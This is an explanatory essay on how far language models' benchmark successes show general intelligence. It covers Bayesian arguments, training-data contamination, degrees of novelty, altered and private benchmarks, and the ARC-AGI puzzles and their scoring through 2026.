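$$P(G \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(S \mid G)\,P(G) + P(S \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the probability of generality before the test, $P(G)$, is 0.2, so $P(N)$ is 0.8, and a general system would pass with probability 0.9. Someone who thinks specialised systems rarely pass such tests might set $P(S \mid N)$ at 0.1. The probability of generality after a pass is then $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)$, or about 69%.

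Now suppose this person learns about dog classifiers, mammogram readers and chess programs, and raises $P(S \mid N)$ to 0.6. The probability that the system is general becomes $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48)$, or about 27%. The pass is still evidence for generality, but it is weak, because it raises the probability only from 20% to 27%. If $P(S \mid N)$ were 0.9, the pass would not be evidence either way, because both kinds of system would be equally likely to pass.

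Which value suits a new problem? A specialised system may or may not be specialised in the right thing, so we can break the number down further:

$$P(S \mid N) = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the system's specialism covers this kind of problem, $a$ is its chance of success if it does, and $b$ is its chance if it doesn't. Suppose that $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0. If developers trained a model heavily on mathematics, $q$ might be 0.7 for a mathematics problem. $P(S \mid N)$ is then 0.56, and a pass brings the probability of generality to about 29%. For a task that nobody seems to have prepared the model for, $q$ might be 0.1, and a pass brings the probability of generality to about 74%.

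The successes of narrow models are evidence about $a$, because they show that a specialist can do very well on new photographs or chess positions within its specialism. They give no information about $q$, which depends on what a particular language model's developers trained it to do. A dog classifier's success is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a language model's success at something far from its training.

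Nearly all people have general intelligence, but very few could prove the cycle double cover conjecture, so $P(S \mid G)$ for that problem should be far below 0.9. The probability that a narrow system would prove it is also tiny, so the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two. A harder problem isn't necessarily a better test of generality, because the added difficulty may lower both probabilities by the same factor. Proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for fifty years is very strong evidence of mathematical ability. It would be equally strong evidence of general ability only if a mathematical specialist were much less likely than a generalist to find the proof, and there is no obvious reason to think so.

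### One model that does many tasks

People who think language models are general rarely rely on a single result, though the argument so far has treated a model's success as one. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made an early case for the generality of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

Chen and colleagues ask for both breadth (ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those areas). Johnson describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues don't require because few people achieve it. They judge that the best models have reached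 the first two levels.

The comparison with a classifier is weakest when the task changes. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as tied to a specific set of tasks, so that people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it after even a small change in the task. This is true of the dog classifier, which is only used for one task. To make it recognise cats, somebody would have to collect labelled photographs of cats and train it again. A language model can translate a letter and then look for a bug in a program using the same internal values, and the user only has to change the request.

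A language model's developers don't have to plan for each of its abilities. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, nearly everyone was surprised by how far GPT-3 generalised, and the paper's author knew of nobody who had predicted that a model trained mostly on English would be able to translate.

Sceptics answer that a model may do many things because its training covered many things. The same 2024 post attributes this view to Chollet, who argued that language models seem to reason only because they have seen enough problems to match new ones to old ones. The evidence at the time included the models' poor results on puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Their scores fell to almost nothing when researchers disguised the puzzles by replacing the ordinary words.

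This evidence has since weakened. The author later noted that the disguises were unnecessarily confusing because they used phrases in which one object could "feast" another. OpenAI's o1-preview then did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and the author concluded that language models were probably capable of general reasoning.

We can add the sceptics' explanation to the Bayesian example. Suppose the prior probability is 0.2 that a system is general, 0.4 that it specialises in one kind of task, and 0.4 that it does well on the wide range of tasks its training covered and badly elsewhere. Suppose also that the probability of success across a wide range of familiar tasks is 0.9 for the general system, almost 0 for the specialist, and 0.8 for the broadly trained system. Success then raises the probability of generality to only about 36%, because it rules out the specialist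 but hardly distinguishes between the other two. If the system also succeeds at a task unlike anything in its training, which a general system would do with probability 0.7 and a broadly trained one with probability 0.1, the probability of generality rises to about 80%.

How much this matters depends on what "general" means. Chen and colleagues judge a system by what it can do now and discount how long it took to learn. They write that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who needed a single year. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so that difference is central for him. Chen and colleagues' approach is often enough to judge whether a model can take over an existing job, but Chollet's is more useful for predicting how it will handle a job that doesn't exist yet.

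*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalises the sceptical answer. It treats a language model's success as competence on particular distributions of tasks, which doesn't establish generality over every possible distribution. This is correct, but it also applies to people. Goldfeder and colleagues call it circular to define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the example of generality.

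Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no single learning method works best for every problem. Like their argument about human brains, the theorem rules out only all-or-nothing generality.

The best reason for caution in inferring broad ability from a benchmark score is that a language model's abilities aren't correlated in the way a person's are. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell observes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, so it is reasonable to infer a lot from a few exam results. But AI systems can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same to a person.

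In one study Mitchell describes, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. All the models they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well ignore such details. But we would have to test them to find out, since a high score on the original problems did not predict how the older models would do on the altered ones. Mitchell also points out that exams for humans rely on the candidate not having memorised large parts of the internet.

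### If machines can see and reason, what is left?

The same successes can support the opposite argument. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that the senses and movement had evolved over a billion years, whereas abstract thought was recent and seemed hard only because people had not yet mastered it.

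By the early 2010s neural networks could recognise objects, and language models now prove theorems. An optimist could conclude that machines have caught up with humans in both perception and reasoning, the two sides of Moravec's paradox, so little remains before they are generally capable. On this view, dog classifiers strengthen the case for language models, since they show that perception, the supposedly difficult part, was manageable too.

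The argument has some force against anyone who thinks machines will never master perception. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, but stopped after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. He warns that robotics could also improve suddenly.

But Narayanan doesn't accept the paradox as a guide to what is left, because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. They are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. If they look only at those two groups, human and machine difficulty will seem to be opposites.

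"Perception and reasoning" is therefore not a complete list of abilities, and models have mastered neither. Classifiers have matched or beaten people at choosing from fixed lists of labels, but GPT-6 Astra still gets most of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* wrong. Mistakes in perception can also lower scores on reasoning tests. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026) traced about 80% of image-reading models' failures on abstract coloured-grid puzzles to mistakes in perceiving the grids. The models therefore seem better at reasoning, and worse at perception, than their scores suggest.

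Narayanan thinks that reasoning is easy for machines only in closed domains with fully specified rules. A chess program can play millions of games and get an immediate, accurate result for each one, but there is no equally quick and accurate way to judge millions of legal arguments. He also doubts that reasoning is one general skill. If he is right, a model's success at proofs is weak evidence that it can give good legal advice, although both involve arguing from premises to a conclusion.

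### A collection of specialists

The optimist's argument also adds together the achievements of different systems. The network that recognises terriers can't prove theorems. Even a collection of a thousand specialised systems, each better than any person at its own task, would not be a general system, because something would still have to decide which one to use.

Suppose a dog is limping. One model names its breed, another reads X-rays and a third estimates drug doses. Someone still has to realise that the dog needs an X-ray, give the result to the dosing model, notice if the recommended dose would be dangerous, and recognise when none of the models fits the case. If a vet does all this, the vet has the general capability, not the models.

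A language model could do part of the vet's job by calling the specialists as tools. The combined system would succeed at more kinds of task than the language model alone, so it would be more general by any definition based on performance. Excluding the tools from the assessment would be odd, since people also rely on calculators and reference books. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* mentions an early example, in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt got very good results on abstract grid puzzles by letting GPT-4o run programs.

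A language model that calls tools still needs judgement. For instance, it has to recognise that a dog breed is a useless answer to a photograph of a cat. Mistakes also build up. The same post reports an argument by Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken about a system that makes a mistake in 5% of steps. If a task needs 15 correct steps in a row, and the mistakes are independent, the system will succeed in only $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%, of its attempts. More reliable models would do much better, as would models that catch and correct their own mistakes.

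Roitblat would set a higher standard, requiring a general system to find its own way of representing a problem and to decide what would count as solving it. People currently do both for narrow models. Chen and colleagues disagree that intelligence requires so much independence. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they would consider intelligent if it answered accurately, even though it spoke only when asked.

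In practice, much depends on what the language model can do when no suitable specialist model exists. If it can work out that the task needs a new classifier, collect suitable examples, train the classifier and check that it works, then the classifier's narrowness does not count against the generality of the whole system. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialised systems because they expect them to outperform generalists, and they say that an AI should be able to learn any important task it cannot yet do. A language model that could build its own specialists would come close to meeting that requirement.

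## When is a problem new to a language model?

How strongly a success supports a claim of general capability depends on $q$, the probability that the model's specialism covers that kind of problem. Anyone who has a dog classifier's training photographs can estimate $q$ by looking through them, but hardly anyone can do the same for a language model. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, along with books, commissioned exercises and text from other models, and most of them don't publish the training data.

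Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. In *Line Goes Up?*, a critique of benchmarks, Fodor (2025) argues that public benchmarks tend to enter the training data soon after release. According to an experiment he cites, GPT-4 had learned five of seven widely used public datasets well enough to produce accurate samples from them.

Developers can search for copies of test questions and delete them, but matching text misses translations, paraphrases and forum posts that explain the trick without quoting the question. A model can also benefit without memorising any answers. As Fodor explains, practice on examples from a benchmark teaches a model that benchmark's regularities, which can raise its score without improving its general reasoning.

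### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" doesn't help

People often ask whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock interpolates to estimate it at one, and extrapolates to estimate it at five. The usual way to extend this to many measurements at once is to say that a new case $x$ is an interpolation if it is a weighted average of the training cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

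$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

An average like this can't lie outside the range of the training cases on any single measurement. That condition is easy to meet with one measurement and nearly impossible with thousands. If the measurements are independent, a new value falls between the lowest and highest of $n$ earlier ones with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$, so the chance that it does so on all $d$ measurements is

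$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^{d}$$

If measurements are independent and there are 1,000 training cases, the chance that a new case falls within the training range on every measurement is 99.8% for one measurement and about two in a billion for 10,000. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, so the true figures are less extreme, but *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for real image collections. By this definition, the dog classifier extrapolates on almost every new photograph, although nobody would call a new photograph of a terrier a new kind of problem.

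Interpolation is harder to define for text, because there is no agreed way to turn a problem into a list of measurements. If the definition is loosened to include anything built from familiar parts, then even the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture may count as interpolation. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, make a similar point about "pattern matching", which can describe everything their models did if there is no limit on how abstract a pattern can be. It is more useful to ask in what respect a problem is new.

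### Degrees of novelty

| What is new | Example | What the model may already know |
|---|---|---|
| Only the numbers | A kennel charges £14 a night. What do six nights cost? | The whole method |
| The combination of steps | The same bill with a discount for a second dog, converted to euros and split between two owners | Each step, though perhaps not in this order |
| The rules | Play a card game that somebody invented this morning and explained in the prompt | Other card games, whose rules may mislead it |
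| The type of task | Work out from a vet's old appointment diaries which dogs were probably littermates | Parts of the job, such as comparing dates and breeds |

The boundaries are blurred. For example, an invented card game may be whist with the suits renamed, in which case only the names are new. The kind of newness in the last row is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the developers did as well as what the model read.

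Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* reserves the term "developer-aware generalization" for success in situations that neither the system nor its developers had met before. Suppose the developers learn that a test will use invented card games, so they write a program that generates a hundred thousand such games and train the model on them. The game in the test will still be new to the model, but its success will partly reflect the developers' foresight. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, abstract problems on coloured grids, to limit this kind of preparation.

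Fodor compares benchmarks to IQ tests. People who practise for an IQ test score higher, but their scores predict less about how they will do on other tasks. He expects the problem to be worse for language models, because developers can fit a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a person.

### Secret questions and recent questions

The most direct way to keep a problem new is to keep it secret. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, keeps part of its index secret. The index is a weighted average of several tests. One of them, AA-Briefcase, gives models office projects with thousands of source files.

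Unpublished questions can still reach a model's developer. Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Sometimes the developer already has the questions. In January 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard unpublished mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

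Hiding only the answers is weaker still, because a developer can pay experts to solve the questions. Developers can also prepare for a type of question without seeing any of the secret ones. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the tasks in AA-Briefcase, along with the instructions that models receive, the tools they may use and the maximum number of steps. This lets outsiders judge whether the test is sensible, but it also makes the secret tasks new examples of a known type.

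Secret questions are also harder to correct, because outsiders can't check them for errors. Fodor cites an analysis that found wrong labels on 30% of a Google dataset about emotions.

Testers can instead use problems that people wrote after the model's training data ended. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination provides new ones every year, but they don't stay new for long. Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 exam with the 2025 one in August 2025, then dropped the 2025 exam from its index in January 2026. A new exam question may also be an old one in different words, and a model that can search the web may find the solution there.

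Familiarity with a type of task can improve a model's score even when the questions differ from those it has seen. In one estimate of this effect, which Fodor reports, models in the GPT-3 series scored about 20 percentage points higher on older benchmarks than on newer ones. Part of that gap could exist because newer benchmarks are harder, since their makers usually want to challenge the latest models.

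A 2024 experiment dealt with that difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI introduced GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K, OpenAI's popular set of school word problems. People wrote the 1,205 new problems without help from language models. The team matched them to the originals in human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answers.

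Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K, with the Phi and Mistral families among the clearest cases. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text word for word also tended to show larger drops, as we would expect if their training data were contaminated. But the strongest models of the time lost very little. In the ImageNet replication, by contrast, every network lost accuracy on the new photographs and the ranking hardly changed. An uneven drop like the one on GSM1k is better evidence than a uniform drop that particular models had been trained on test problems.

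### Altering problems that models know

Writing new problems is slow, so many researchers change old ones instead. SciEval, a science benchmark, uses a program to generate some of its questions. According to Fodor, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the benchmark's published physics questions but only 26% of the generated ones. He takes the gap as a sign of how extensive contamination is. The gap supports his conclusion only to the extent that the two sets are equally hard, and a question generated from a formula may require more calculation than a published one.

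GSM-Symbolic avoids much of this problem by staying close to the originals. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that knew the method should have scored about the same on every version, but some small models' scores varied a good deal. Gemma2-9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set of versions than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

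The arithmetic problems with irrelevant remarks that Mitchell describes came from the same work. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The total is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores on problems like this one fell by up to 65%. The models could evidently do the arithmetic but chose the wrong calculation. School problems rarely contain irrelevant details, so this is a natural mistake for a system trained on them.

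Other altered tests from those years gave similar results. Fodor describes a study of false-belief tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person holds a mistaken belief. GPT-4 got nearly everything right on some of the five versions and nothing right on two. In another study, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 points.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models, including GPT-4, on 11 tasks and on "counterfactual" versions that need the same kind of reasoning under unusual rules. For example, 15 plus 26 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic but 42 in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. Other versions used a programming language that counts positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places. The models did consistently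 worse on the counterfactual versions, though often better than chance.

Simple check questions helped to show whether a model had misunderstood the new rule or failed to apply it. Even so, a drop in score doesn't show that a model had merely memorised the ordinary version. Most people add more slowly and less accurately in base nine than in base ten, but not because they have memorised every base-ten sum. They have practised the base-ten procedure until it is reliable and have to work out the base-nine one as they go. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4 had some general grasp of these procedures and a much better grasp of the familiar cases.

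The disguised block-stacking puzzles mentioned earlier, from *PlanBench* (2022) by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, show the same difficulty more clearly. They replace "unstack" with "feast" and "put down" with "succumb" but keep the logic, so an ordinary planning program treats the plain and disguised versions as identical. GPT-4o later solved about 35% of 600 plain puzzles and none of the disguised ones.

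The confusing replacement words may account for part of that drop, since a reader has to keep ignoring what "feast" normally means. Another version used random strings of letters, which have no misleading meaning, and OpenAI's o1-preview found it even harder, so misleading words can't be the whole explanation. But random strings are also hard to keep track of, which is why people use meaningful names. To find out how much of the drop is peculiar to language models, researchers would have to give people the disguised puzzles, with pen and paper and plenty of time.

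### Invented languages

Copies of the answers are least likely to exist when researchers have invented the whole system. Zimmerman and colleagues wrote descriptions of fictional languages that combine rare features with some not known in any real language. The models received a description in ordinary English and no example sentences. The correct output was therefore improbable as text, and a model that relied only on which words usually occur together would tend to get it wrong.

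The target was the strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. In the strong version, surface patterns such as which words tend to occur together are enough to explain everything a model does. Zimmerman and colleagues tested it with three families of tasks:

- In one, the prompt exposes the model to certain material, and the question is whether the model follows the instructions about using it or simply echoes it. A prompt that names a word and forbids it would be a simple case.
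- Another sets the usual associations between words against an instruction that makes those associations irrelevant.
- The third asks for translations that keep the relations between the parts of a sentence while nearly everything on the surface changes. These have an answer key.

The models were GPT-4o, Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo, and a base version of Llama, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt for all but one rule, in case a particular phrasing helped or hurt.

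Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, though one of the two translation rules was much harder than the other. Llama's outputs moved in the right direction, but less strongly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong claim is false, even for base models, but they also found that familiar wording still strongly influenced what the models wrote.

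The results from Zimmerman and colleagues are good evidence against the claim that no language model can follow an unfamiliar rule, since one model that does so often enough to exclude luck is enough to refute it. They are much weaker evidence about how well models handle new rules in general. With 50 outputs, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Zimmerman and colleagues have so far reported on only some of their 14 rules, and they say they did not choose the models for a controlled comparison.

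Not everything about an invented language is new to a model. Somebody has to explain the rules in English, using ideas such as tense and word order that are common in a model's training data. In the study, the rules are therefore new (the third row of the table above), but the type of task is not. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of 2026, but its success still shows that language models can do the task. The study doesn't show how much better the newest models would do.

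### When a ranking went mostly private

If contamination strongly affected model rankings, giving more weight to private questions should have changed their order. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private questions and answers in its index to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. It raised the weight to 60% in version 5, announced on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

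Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The bigger change affected open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of these models on version 5, with 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), gives the highest score among models with released weights as only 32. The top scores soon went out of date, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later reported Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with 65.

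IT之家 concludes that the private questions removed points that developers had gained by tuning their models to public ones. That may be partly true, but the details don't support it well. According to the weights that Artificial Analysis publishes, private tests already made up about 45% of the previous version of the index, so their share rose by only about 15 percentage points. At the same time, the company added or revised tests that make up 65% of the new index.

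Two of the widest gaps were on tests that are not private. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between their overall scores. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. But on the private programming test FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, slightly more than the 25.7% scored by Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

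Kimi had the highest score of all the models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, at 67%. Its developers may have prepared it for that test, or it may be good at this kind of work. A cleaner experiment would compare each model's scores on public and private questions that the same people had drawn from the same source. GSM1k was an attempt at this. A model trained on the public questions would then do worse on the private ones, and a difference in subject matter could not explain the gap.

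### What changed with newer models

The effect of new numbers shrank before the effect of new combinations of steps. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original GSM8K problems and the GSM-Symbolic versions, but fell to 88% when the researchers made the problems two clauses longer. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, stayed at about 94% on the longer problems.

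Newer models have also improved on problems with new rules. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain block puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, while GPT-4o had solved none of the disguised ones. *PlanBench* had been public for two years by then, so OpenAI could have prepared for it. Even so, o1-preview scored 45 points lower on the disguised puzzles than on the plain ones, and it solved only 37.3% when the disguise used random strings.

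Irrelevant remarks also remained a problem, lowering accuracy from 95% to 63% for GPT-4o and from 95% to 77% for o1-preview. The newer model lost about half as much, but still got more than a fifth of the school problems wrong when they included such remarks.

These figures are two years old. Testing GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on the kiwi problem would not update them, because people have discussed the problem so widely that a current model was very likely trained on the explanation. Researchers would need problems with a kind of irrelevant detail that nobody has published, and could use those problems only until the results were published.

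## What do the ARC-AGI puzzle results show?

Developers soon become familiar with any public test, so François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to stay unfamiliar for longer by giving every puzzle its own rule and keeping many of the puzzles secret. He released the first set in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Language models did very badly at first on each of the three versions so far, and the best models now get nearly everything right.

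### From grids to games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output in each pair, and then one more input. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing output. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to copy the input and turn its largest shape blue. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but needs more steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

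The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, ideas that practically everyone has without schooling. People know that an object stays the same object when it moves, that a shape can be inside or outside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers leave out words, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This removes the advantage a language model gets from having read far more than any person, but practice still helps, since anyone who had solved a thousand grid puzzles would probably be quicker at the next one.

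ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes mean or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

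To keep the games different, the designers looked for programs that could solve two games at once. If such a program was no more than half the length of two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar. They published only 25 games. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test models on the developers' own servers, and the last 55 are for a competition. The unpublished games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

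*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC-AGI as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Narayanan warned about this kind of selection in connection with Moravec's paradox. If designers look for tasks that models fail, low scores at launch result partly from that search. How quickly scores rise afterwards, and why, is more informative.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how economically a model plays. At launch, the score for each completed level was

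$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the score is $0.1^2$, or 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. In official tests the first of these models would actually get nothing, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used about five times the human number of actions.

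Later levels count for more. Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(1) + 4(0.25) + 5(0)}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%$$

The overall score is the average across games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

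The baseline comes from members of the public, ten of whom tried each game without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April 2026 the foundation had replaced this with the median person among those who completed the level, which is easier to match. If the second-best person needed 10 actions and the median person needed 14, a model that took 20 would score 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one.

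The April version also gives a model a little extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, which can offset a poor result on another level of the same game. A score of 100% therefore means the model finished every level and was, on balance, at least as efficient as a typical successful person.

The foundation claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people finished it, so most people may have failed some of the games. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026, changes this to a claim that people reliably score over 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored about 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate fits the scoring rules better. About half of the people who complete a level need more actions than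 the median, which the formula penalises, and those who give up get nothing.

### How the scores rose

In 2020, 913 teams entered a competition on ARC-AGI-1. The winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later, the best entry reached 53.5% by adjusting a neural network separately for each puzzle. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview, a language model trained to reason step by step, scored nearly 80%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for longer, and the best competition entry of 2025 scored only 24% on it.

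The table shows scores in per cent for some of the models that ARC Prize and the press have reported since then.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7 | 9.9 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 72.1 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 or 99.9 |
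| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses (software that manages a model's memory and tools during a test). The model scored lower with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize lists only the higher score for GPT-6 and doesn't state which harness produced the other scores on the list, so the scores above 97% may all depend on an adapter.

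Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. When the games came out in March 2026, no model reached 1%, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and in July Alberto extrapolated from that score that models would master the games by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, did so in less than two months.

Chollet had argued for years that language models only match new problems to old ones. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, he and his colleagues still hold this view of models that answer without reasoning step by step. But they credit reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to deal with a problem that one hasn't practised. They add that these models reason well only about subjects that their training covered and in which answers can be checked exactly. They write that human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge in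 this way. That seems too strong, since a good lawyer may reason badly about a faulty engine. But the lawyer could probably learn about engines from much less material than a model would need.

They also suspect that high scores on the first two versions partly reflect training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, and can repeat this millions of times. The foundation found a clue when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. This shows that the model was familiar with the puzzles, but not how much the familiarity raised its score or whether anyone at Google intended it.

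Two rows of the table suggest that skill at the grid puzzles carries over poorly to the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and are about 2 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but they are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. A difference in harness could account for some of that gap. Unless it accounts for most of the gap, a score above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is very weak evidence that a model can learn an unknown game.

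Developers could have prepared for the games as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. It compares the result with one from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other models, and its gain over Claude Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

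Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on. Stating a game's rules before playing it is hard to explain without earlier exposure to similar games. People have such exposure too, and anyone who has played a few video games will try the arrow keys first.

### Memory or outside help?

A game takes many moves, and the harness determines what a model can still see of earlier moves when it makes the next one. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and the private reasoning behind each move is lost. The Provider Adapter preserves this reasoning from one request to the next in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation becomes too long, the adapter condenses the older parts, which developers call "compaction".

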